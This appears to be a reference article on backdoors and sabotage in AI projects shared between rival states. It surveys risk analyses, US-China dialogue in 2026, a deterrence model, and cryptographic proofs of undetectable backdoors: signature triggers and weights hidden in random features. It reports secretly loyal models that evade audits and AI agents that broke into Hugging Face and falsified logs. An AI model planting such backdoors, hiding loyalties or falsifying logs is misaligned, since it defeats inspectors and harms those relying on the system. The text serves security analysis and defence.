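# Backdoors and sabotage in jointly developed AI infrastructure and research

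## Joint AI work and the access it gives to partners

In joint artificial intelligence (AI) development, two or more institutions contribute code, data, models, hardware or staff to one shared system. Universities, companies and government institutes do such work across borders, including between rival states. Every partner gains some access to what the others use, and can use that access for an attack. A partner might plant a backdoor, a hidden function that lets whoever planted it change a system's behaviour or gain access to it. It might also commit sabotage, deliberate damage to a system or research result, with or without a backdoor.

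In a hypothetical case, public institutes in two rival countries agree to write a program for testing AI models. The program gives a model a fixed set of questions, records the answers and calculates a score. Each institute installs it on its own servers, alongside models it has shown to nobody else, because the program needs access to a model to test it. The models are stored there as files of weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour, so anyone who copies a model's weights has a copy of the model.

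Suppose an engineer at one institute adds a few lines of code to the program. The lines do nothing in ordinary use, but when a particular phrase appears in a file of test questions, they make the program award a pass whatever the model answered. The added lines are a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger, the input or condition that activates it. If the engineer had instead corrupted the other institute's stored results, that would have been sabotage without a backdoor.

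The attacker might also work outside both institutes. A testing program usually relies on software packages that strangers wrote and keep updating, and it runs on chips that neither institute made. These packages and chips are part of the program's supply chain, which includes all the people, components and steps involved in building, delivering and updating it. Even two institutes that trust each other completely therefore depend on many parties they have never met.

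### Which joint work gives access

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines three words that writers on the subject often use interchangeably. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue those goals independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards beneficial uses but set up no joint effort to act on it. In collaboration, the parties pursue a shared goal jointly, as the American and British AI Safety Institutes did when they tested a model together. Cooperation covers both.

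Scholars of international relations and of management draw these lines differently, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. Their division is useful for security questions because one party's code, equipment or staff normally enter another party's systems through collaboration, not through a minister signing a statement.

Rivals have collaborated on sensitive technology before, with widely varying levels of access. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons information, so the United States only had to share a description. The International Space Station, which they cite as a case of pooled costs and expertise, required American and Russian agencies to depend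 on each other's hardware for years. A shared AI computing centre would create a similar dependence. Academics and companies often collaborate for reasons unrelated to diplomacy, such as a colleague's expertise or entry to a foreign market.

### What a partner can touch

This access lets a partner do four kinds of harm. It can steal secrets, such as weights, unpublished data or details of a data centre's defences. It can alter a system's behaviour, for example by making a model give bad answers when its input contains a trigger. It can falsify results, which matters most when the shared work is a test or an inspection. It can also make a shared system slow, unreliable or unusable.

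The table matches these harms to six things that partners share. The entries on clusters, verification devices and joint tests draw largely on Bucknall and colleagues, and the others follow from how developers build and train models.

| Shared component | What a partner can touch | When | Harm this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and updates that the other side runs on its own machines | While writing the software and at every later update | Theft of any file within the program's reach; falsified scores; loss of service |
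| Datasets | Training examples, their labels, and test questions | Before training or testing, and whenever someone adds data | Altered behaviour in models trained on the data; falsified results if a model has already seen the test questions |
| Models | The weights and the training process | During training and before handover; any change stays in the recipient's copy | Altered behaviour; theft of the weights |
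| Computing clusters | Hardware, system software, stored data and other users' work | From construction until shutdown | Theft of models and data; altered behaviour; loss of service; use of the computing power for harmful projects |
| Verification devices | The device's design and software, and the host's site during a visit | During design and at each inspection | Falsified results that hide a breach; theft of details about hardware and security |
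| Joint test exercises | The testing system and the model under test | For the length of the exercise, often before the model's release | Theft of secrets about the model; falsified results; altered behaviour |

A partner can still affect a project after its access ends. If it leaves after a year, others may still be training models in the third year on a dataset it contributed to. This gives data poisoning (adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants) a particular advantage, because the victim carries out the training and the attacker never has to touch the finished model. Code is different because each update makes it uncertain again what the other side is running, even if both partners inspected the original version line by line.

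A partner's access also depends on where the other side installs the shared component. The testing program in the invented case would be fairly harmless on an isolated machine with a public model, but it could do serious damage if installed alongside unreleased weights with an internet connection. A partner that plants a backdoor in shared code is supposed to run that code too, so it must either keep a clean copy for itself or accept that a rival who finds the backdoor may use it in return.

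Computing clusters put more parties in contact with each other than the other components do. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a shared cluster makes it easier for each partner to notice if another is using it to build a strategic lead, because everyone works on the same system. This argument is reasonable for large training runs, which use a lot of computing power for a long time, but weaker for a small change to the system software, which may use hardly any. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a machine set up for safety research can run harmful projects if nobody restricts its use. They add that connecting shared infrastructure to existing national systems may oblige a state to disclose details of those systems.

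A verification mechanism is a technical procedure for checking another party's claims about its AI systems or computing, such as how much computing power it used for a training run. A party that helps design a verification device could insert what Bucknall and colleagues call a "verification backdoor" and use it to fake compliance with an agreement. Operating the device during a data centre visit could also let an inspector collect information about the host's hardware and its weaknesses.

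The risk of joint testing depends on the form of the work. Bucknall and colleagues judge that partners take on limited risk if they only write a set of test questions together, whereas a full exercise may require privileged access to the testing systems and the model. Access to the model can be black-box, which allows only queries, or white-box, which also allows inspection of its weights and internal activity. An evaluator with white-box access can usually learn more about whether a model is safe, but can also take more from it. This is one reason Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure and evaluations more difficult areas for rivals to cooperate on than verification research and common protocols.

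### Who might be responsible

Bucknall and colleagues refer to "motivated actors" without saying who they might be. These actors could include a partner state, a partner institution, a single insider, or an outsider who has compromised a partner. They have different means, so a defence that works against one may be useless against another.

A state can order or pressure an institution on its territory to cooperate with its intelligence services, possibly without the knowledge of the scientists on the joint project. The state can also wait for years, and it may have influence over chip makers or network operators elsewhere in the supply chain. An institution acting for itself would have narrower aims, such as a better score for its own model or a look at a competitor's methods, and would mostly be limited to the access that the project gives it.

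An insider acts against their employer's wishes, perhaps for money or out of a grievance, and can use any permissions that come with the job. A graduate student who can change shared code may therefore be more dangerous than a director who cannot.

An outsider can break into a partner's systems even when both institutions are honest. The attacker steals a password or takes over a server and then looks like a trusted colleague. The outsider can also be an AI agent. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* repeats a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents using OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers exchange models and datasets, and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

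These categories overlap, since a state can recruit an insider or hire an outsider. They are also hard to tell apart after an attack. A malicious change made under one engineer's account fits all four explanations, and falsified logs make the culprit even harder to identify. Background checks may reveal a partner's ties to a military, but they cannot predict that someone will steal its passwords. Inspectors can check the shared code without knowing who the attacker is, although this helps only if they recognise the malicious change. Misidentifying the culprit can end a project with a partner who did nothing wrong.

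### Joint work in late 2026

Researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues (April 2025). In AI safety research, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and stayed ahead for the rest of the period studied. Most American papers in the field still had no foreign co-author. The figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they do not show how the more recent technology disputes have affected these ties. They are also only a rough guide to exposure, because they count co-authors of a mathematical paper, who may share only a manuscript, together with co-authors of an experiment, who may share code, data and accounts on the same machines.

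Companies have built closer connections. Microsoft Research Asia, founded in 1998, is the most prominent example from AI software that Bucknall and colleagues give. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced deep learning. People from both countries can work for the same employer in such a laboratory, so insiders are a more direct risk to it than a foreign partner institution is.

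National AI institutes had begun testing models together by the time Bucknall and colleagues wrote. The American and British institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot exercise with two software tools, Inspect from the UK institute and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. These efforts are the nearest real counterparts to the program in the invented case, but each tool came from one country and the others only used it. An institute that adopts a foreign tool has to trust its maker, while two institutes that write a tool together have to trust each other's contributions, and each might assume that the other has checked the tool.

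Cooperation on AI between Washington and Beijing has so far been mainly talk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's Commerce Ministry announced that officials held the first round in the United States in September as part of existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that after Xi visited Washington later that month, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the dialogue would continue in November and the two sides would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In its announcement, the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify its use or what information each side would share,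 according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

By the definitions above, most of this is coordination. Experts who spoke to VOA thought the two governments might agree to notify each other of incidents but did not expect them to discuss technological cooperation. One of them, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo, said the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Expectations in China were similar. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, listed three subjects for November: a common grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider international framework. None of these would require either country to run the other's software.

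US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came a little closer to technical work in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him. Such an exchange would offer little opportunity for tampering, because each country could still test its own models with its own tools, but it could give away secrets. Bucknall and colleagues point out that techniques for getting the best performance out of a model during a test can also help a developer improve it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

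Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would have to rely on the other's word.

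A shared computing cluster has become less plausible. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as due that month. It is unknown whether the delegations met or agreed on any technical work. None of these accounts of the earlier meetings mentions shared code, a shared model or a joint test.

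## Which joint projects are exposed, according to risk analyses

Rival governments have done little joint technical work on AI, so anyone deciding which projects to allow has to rely largely on experts' reasoning about what could go wrong. Bucknall and colleagues reasoned this way about four areas of AI safety where people had proposed or begun international cooperation.

The four areas are verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

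Bucknall and colleagues rated each area on four risks. Joint work might advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including in dangerous directions. It might help a rival catch up with the leading country. It might expose secrets about other technology, since partners estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may need to know that infrastructure in detail. It might also let someone do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor or misusing shared computers.

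| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

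### Opportunities for harm in each area

Joint work on protocols gives partners the least opportunity for harm because they write documents and do not handle each other's AI systems. They can still try to write the rules in their own favour. Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese actors have pushed standards through an international body, and that other Chinese actors could then justify imposing those standards on foreign companies because a World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards. They consider such misuse exceptional.

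A verification mechanism can contain the "verification backdoor" described earlier. Suppose two countries agree to limit the computing power used for training and jointly write a program to measure it. If one of them hides a function in the program that lowers its own readings, it can exceed the limit and still pass every inspection. Bucknall and colleagues expect the difficulty of hiding such a function to vary greatly between mechanisms. They suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

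They also see an advantage in building these mechanisms together, because each country is more likely to trust one it helped design. They want the cooperation to extend as far down the hardware and software layers as possible. A country that contributes to more layers can check more of the mechanism, but it also has more places to tamper with it.

Infrastructure is the only area rated as a moderate opportunity for harm, because a partner could tamper with a shared system or misuse it without changing it.

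In evaluations, a rival's opportunity to do harm comes mostly from joint tests of models rather than from shared test questions. Bucknall and colleagues think there is only a low chance that a rival could do harm completely undetected even in a joint test, but they give no detection rate to support this.

Evaluations and verification therefore have the same rating for opportunities to do harm, so these ratings give partners worried only about backdoors no reason to prefer verification to evaluations as a whole. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder to cooperate on mainly because of the other risks. For example, testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires specialist knowledge that a state would not want to share, and methods of getting the best performance from a model can help a rival improve its own.

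All these ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues based them on the nature of the work and on historical precedents, without counting attacks or trying to plant backdoors. They did not attach a probability to "moderate", and the ratings do not measure how much damage an attack would cause. A backdoor in a mechanism that enforces an arms agreement could do far more damage than one in a research tool, even though verification has the lower rating. Bucknall and colleagues also did not assess the benefits of each area, and they say that the greater difficulty of infrastructure and evaluations is no reason to avoid those areas.

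Their approach has gained some support in both countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites their paper in support of "areas of mutual interest", where competing developers can collaborate with minimal risk to themselves. The participants listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include people from Alibaba and Shanghai AI Lab as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. This support makes the idea more politically acceptable but adds no independent evidence that the low-risk areas are safe.

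### Who might attack, and by what route

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines who might tamper with the most advanced American models. It distinguishes model sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. This definition of sabotage is narrower than the usual one and would not cover corrupting another institute's stored test results.

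Developers would probably notice sabotage fairly easily, because the model would do worse on ordinary performance tests. Subversion includes political bias, which evaluators can find by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects, and backdoors that stay inactive until a trigger appears. Its most advanced form is a secret loyalty, where a model works out for itself how to advance an attacker's interests without needing a trigger.

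Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time lacked the abilities this last form requires. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into models with publicly available weights, and that black-box audits do not detect them. The paper's definition covers any undisclosed loyalty, so these findings do not show that models can yet scheme for an attacker on their own.

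Data poisoning is the main route for both kinds of attack. A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and then adjusts its behaviour with smaller, mostly private datasets. Anyone can try to poison the first stage, pre-training, by putting harmful text online, but they cannot be sure that the developer will collect it or that it will get through the filters. Poisoning the second stage, post-training, usually requires an insider, who can study the filters and write data to get past them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also check this data less carefully. An outsider could still influence some post-training by giving a public chatbot's worst answers a "thumbs up".

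An attacker could also replace a model's weights with those of a poisoned copy. Banerjee and Aarne think the most promising defence is a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, which a developer can compare with the weights in use.

They consider states the most likely attackers, because states have strategic motives, large budgets and a record of attacks on sensitive technology. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to attack, though they expect terrorists to succeed less often. They think AI systems pursuing their own goals may soon become capable of such attacks. They rate criminals seeking money as less likely to attack, because theft and ransomware pay better. Among insiders, they are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. They also warn about junior engineers, who work directly with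 the training data.

In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne agree with sceptics that sabotage was unlikely at the AI capability levels of the time, because the United States and China were not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and weapons development did not yet depend on AI. This concession covers attempts to degrade a model, but not backdoors. They expect it to become outdated as AI becomes more important to weapons. There are some signs of growing military interest in AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military had sought to use AI to make decisions faster, although this is different from using AI to design weapons.

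Past cases are only a limited guide to how likely sabotage is. In a separate post, Banerjee writes that he knows of few successful operations, but that the most successful ones may never become public because victims are reluctant to admit them and attackers have no reason to publicize them.

This threat model has two gaps when applied to joint projects. First, Banerjee and Aarne set aside bugs that an attacker plants in training infrastructure to slow development, although they find such attacks "quite plausible". Bucknall and colleagues see the greatest opportunity for harm in infrastructure. Second, Banerjee and Aarne do not treat a foreign partner as a separate kind of attacker. A partner institution under state pressure could combine the state's resources with an insider's access, which would make it more dangerous than classing it as either a state attacker or an insider suggests.

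### The case for and against working with a rival

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, oppose cooperation with China in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024). Their main example is a 2006 agreement that put the AP1000 reactor, made by the American company Westinghouse, at the centre of China's nuclear energy programme. They write that organisations tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from Westinghouse over the next decade, and that China had a state-owned competitor by 2020. They expect Beijing to treat AI safety the same way, offering cooperation in return for access to American technology, breaking the agreement, and then asking for more concessions.

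This is a serious argument against assuming that an agreement will restrain a partner. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the Westinghouse case is about theft, and a partner that wants to copy a reactor has good reason to keep the design working.

AI safety research can also strengthen a competitor without theft. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that many methods for making AI safer also make it more capable. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RAND contrasts such methods with the nuclear safety devices that the United States described to the Soviet Union. RAND still sees a possible case for some early engagement, because the United States and China may need working relationships if they later decide to cooperate.

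*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership of American allies to build advanced models and rejects including adversaries because of an "unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft". It still suggests that the partnership could become the main site for monitoring AI, much as inspectors monitor arms agreements, so refusing to build models with rivals does not rule out building tools to inspect them.

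Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that refusing such work would do more harm than pursuing it. They warn that in an AI race, a country that falls behind may fear that its rival is about to gain permanent military dominance, and so may attack while it still can. Disarmament would remove this danger, but both countries would lose the technology's medical and economic benefits. They could instead share their best models, which cost almost nothing to copy, but neither could be sure that the other wasn't hiding a better one.

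Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that both governments merge two leading companies into the best AI laboratory in the world. The laboratory would produce one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, so that neither gained an advantage from the shared technology.

They do not discuss backdoors or sabotage, which is a substantial omission. Both national versions could inherit a backdoor from the base model, and each government would have an incentive to plant one that only it could trigger. The countries might then appear equally strong while one could disable the other's systems. Each would also need a way to check that the other was not secretly running a better laboratory.

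Goldstein and Salib can reply that a race has similar dangers. Banerjee and Aarne say they would be particularly concerned about attacks by states during an AI arms race between the United States and China. If refusing joint work intensifies such a race, it could increase attempts to tamper with AI systems from outside. Neither work estimates the size of this effect, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

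Other supporters want much less than a shared laboratory. ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) summarises the views of Daniel Castro, who favours joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He thinks the two countries can do this without adopting the same laws. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that unsafe Chinese systems also harm American interests. It cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former officials who say talks would also give Washington a better view of China's advances and vulnerabilities.

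*The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a 2026 Korea Times column, proposes a compromise in which each side learns what the other fears and what it is doing about it, without a broad agreement or an assumption of trust. The column reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results with any release over the previous year. Publishing more of these results would give foreign governments useful information without giving them access to anyone's code.

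### What a joint project adds to existing access

Much of this disagreement depends on what a rival could do without the joint project. Refusing a project offers little protection if the rival can reach the same system through public data, open-source code (code that anyone can read and propose changes to) or trade. The comparison below is an inference from the attack routes in Banerjee and Aarne and the forms of access in Bucknall and colleagues.

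| Joint activity | What a rival could often do without it | What the project adds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing protocols | Read published standards and propose changes to them | Influence over the text, but no access to AI systems |
| Writing test questions for publication | Train its models on the questions after publication | Knowledge of the questions beforehand |
| Writing open-source code | Submit changes, possibly under a false name | The other side's trust, and knowledge of where it runs the code |
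| Supplying post-training data | Send misleading feedback to a public chatbot, or recruit an insider | A direct route into training, and perhaps knowledge of the filters |
| Testing an unreleased model | Question released models, or try to break in | Authorised access before release |
| Running a shared computing cluster | Sell components to the operator, or attack over the internet | Accounts, visits to the site, and details of its security |

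A joint project adds little to a rival's ability to poison pre-training data, because the rival can already plant text on the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a security researcher who put a backdoor into the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories, without any partnership with the company. A partner might still learn which sources the developer uses and how it filters them. It could then plant a few well-chosen documents, while an outsider would have to plant many and hope that some were included.

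A joint project adds much more risk when it gives a partner access to private post-training data, unreleased weights or administrator accounts. The partner receives this access as part of the work, and colleagues expect it to make changes, whereas an outsider would have to break in or recruit an employee and risk being caught each time.

This difference may shrink. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post from May 2026, predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI systems can automate AI research. If so, a joint project with one of those companies would add less to the access such a state already has. But this is a forecast, and it would not apply to a small university laboratory that no intelligence service has infiltrated.

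The same joint project may add more risk between two countries that have cut their commercial ties than between two that trade freely. When a country stops buying a rival's components and stops selling it advanced chips, the rival loses some of its existing access, which a shared cluster could restore.

On this evidence, refusing to write protocols or public test questions with a rival gives little protection against backdoors, considerably less than refusing to share post-training data, administrator accounts or unreleased weights.

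### When a partner would plant a backdoor

A partner who could plant a backdoor may choose not to for fear of being caught. Banerjee and Aarne note that even states have to consider diplomatic consequences and retaliation. But the ability to find a backdoor may not be enough to deter a partner from planting one.

Let G be the partner's gain from a backdoor that nobody discovers, and L the penalty it suffers if others discover the backdoor and identify the partner as responsible. The chance of discovery is d. The chance that the victims then correctly identify the partner is a. The partner plants the backdoor when its expected gain is greater than its expected penalty:

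(1 − d)G > d·a·L

Rearranging this gives the chance of discovery above which planting no longer pays:

d = G / (G + a·L)

Suppose G is 10 and L is 40, measured in the same unit. If the victims always identify the culprit, a is 1 and the threshold is 10 / (10 + 40), or 0.2. If they identify the culprit only one time in four, a is 0.25 and the threshold rises to 10 / (10 + 0.25 × 40), or 0.5.

| Chance of identifying the culprit (a) | Chance of discovery needed to deter (d) |
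|---|---|
| 1 | more than 0.2 |
| 0.5 | more than 0.33 |
| 0.25 | more than 0.5 |
| 0 | certain discovery |

If a project's inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding a backdoor, the partner's expected gain from planting it is 7. When attribution is certain, the expected penalty is 12, so the partner does not plant it. If the probability of attribution, a, falls to 0.25, the expected penalty falls to 3, which is less than the gain, even though the inspectors are as good as before. Records of who made each change could therefore deter an attack even if they did not help find the backdoor.

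The penalty can include losing the project itself. A partner that expects years of useful results has more to lose than one that joined for a single exercise, so a valuable project may deter tampering better than a token one. But a valuable project may also provide more access, which increases G.

The calculation assigns no value to a discovered backdoor, although the partner may have used it for months before its discovery. If a backdoor brings in 4 of the 10 units before it is discovered, the threshold with a at 0.25 rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to plant the backdoor and the partner's other options, such as attacking through a supplier instead of the shared code.

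It also assumes that one decision-maker receives the gain and bears the penalty. A state may gain from an attack while the engineer who carried it out goes to prison, and an engineer with a grievance may not care about their country's reputation. The victims may also not carry out their threat, because a public accusation could reveal how they found the backdoor or end a project they still want.

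The formula also leaves out mistaken accusations. An outsider who wanted to break up the project could plant a backdoor under a partner's account and hope that someone discovered it, and better inspection would then help the attacker. The victim's loss is missing as well, so a backdoor that a partner is unlikely to plant may still be too dangerous to risk. The values of d and a are invented here. Neither Bucknall and colleagues nor Banerjee and Aarne estimate them for a real joint project. A partner that believes its backdoor can't be found will set d close to zero, whatever the penalty.

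## Mathematical proofs on whether a backdoor can be hidden

A partner's decision to plant a backdoor depends heavily on d, the chance that someone discovers it. Inspectors can usually raise d by searching harder. But cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any practical search of the model, while other proofs favour the defender.

A defender can try to detect a backdoor (establish that a system contains one), reconstruct it (work out the rule that decides which inputs are triggers), or remove it (stop the planted behaviour). Success at one does not guarantee success at another. In the invented testing program, an engineer who notices code that compares each test file with a scrambled phrase has detected a backdoor but may be unable to unscramble the phrase. A colleague who reinstalls the program from a clean copy removes the backdoor without learning that it existed.

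### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few minor details in any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants.

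The company could build such a backdoor from a digital signature, a standard method of proving who wrote a message. The signer uses a private key to calculate the signature, a string of bits, from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature for a new message.

The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model. The check reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. On almost every input the signature is invalid, and the original model's answer goes through unchanged. When the signature is valid, the check replaces that answer with one the attacker chose.

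An inspector with black-box access can send the model as many inputs as time allows, but the backdoor changes the output only when an input contains a valid signature. Finding such an input without the private key would amount to forging a signature, so any efficient method of detecting the backdoor through queries would also break the signature scheme.

Simpler triggers are much easier to find. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the trigger is a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000, an inspector who can recognise the planted behaviour needs at most 50,000 trials. If the trigger is instead a 128-bit signature, and only one string of bits is valid for a given message, a random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 in 10³⁹. A computer that had made a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance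 of success.

A long fixed phrase can be as hard to guess as a signature. Nine random tokens from the same vocabulary give about 2 × 10⁴² combinations, more than the number of 128-bit strings. But anyone who sees the phrase can copy it into a new input, whereas a signature works only for its own message. A defender who intercepts a hundred signed inputs still cannot make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. The defender can still feed an intercepted input to the model again and show other people the result.

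The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist. Cryptographers can build them from any one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but too hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, although much everyday computer security depends on them. In the proof, "undetectable" means only that no inspection method can find the backdoor in a reasonable amount of computing time.

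White-box access gives the inspector a better chance. The signature check is an extra component, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it from someone who reads the network. An inspector who recognises the component could remove the backdoor by deleting it, even without being able to produce a trigger.

Further training is a less reliable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can modify any neural network, adding one layer, so that the usual training method does not change it. This protection might expose the attacker, since a recipient who tried to adapt the model to a new task would find that it no longer learned anything.

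*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working signature backdoor for models that classify images. The backdoor's main drawback was the computation needed to process the signatures. It too was hidden only from inspectors limited to querying the model.

### Hiding a backdoor in the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor from inspectors with white-box access, but only in a much narrower class of models. Their main example is a training method called Random Fourier Features. The developer fills the network's first layer with random numbers, and training sets only the weights of the last layer, which combines the first layer's outputs into a yes or no answer.

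Each unit in the first layer calculates

cos(2π(g·x + b))

Here x is the input, written as a list of numbers, g is the unit's list of random weights, and b is a random offset. The expression g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The last layer multiplies each unit's output by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative.

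The attacker draws the weights g from a slightly different random distribution, so that for a secret list of numbers k, g·k is almost always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts the angle in almost every cosine by about half a circle. Suppose that g·x + b is 0.1 for one unit, which gives cos(36°), or about 0.81. If g·k is 3.5, adding k raises the sum to 3.6, and the unit gives cos(216°), or about −0.81. The sign also flips in almost every other unit, so the total changes sign and a rejected loan becomes an approved one.

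To anyone who doesn't know k, the altered weights look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which mathematicians have shown is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The proof assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems is too hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern planted in random data.

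The attacker in these constructions runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client that has checked both can still receive a backdoored model. As a defence, the client can supply the random numbers itself, or several parties can generate them together by a procedure that works as long as one of them is honest. The client would also need proof that the trainer used those numbers, and producing it takes considerably more computing than the training. If the training is reproducible, the client could repeat it instead.

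This backdoor lacks the signature's protection against copying. Anyone who obtains an input before and after the attacker changed it can subtract one from the other to get k, which works on every other input too.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with ordinary numerical software and found no statistical difference between the backdoored models and clean ones, though they did not reproduce the lattice part of the proof. The backdoor is therefore more than a theoretical possibility, but few current systems resemble the models it applies to. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A large language model has many layers, and training changes nearly all of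 its weights.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box concealment, where a backdoor stays hidden from an inspector who can see the whole model, to networks with many layers. The first layer must still be random and untrained, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor lets an attacker change an input substantially while barely changing the output, which could cause false alarms or missed detections in a sensitive system. If the first layer compresses its input enough, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish a backdoored model from one without a backdoor.

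Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work better than those the backdoor's owner makes with it. The backdoor may still be undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over other skilled attackers.

### Models that nobody can read

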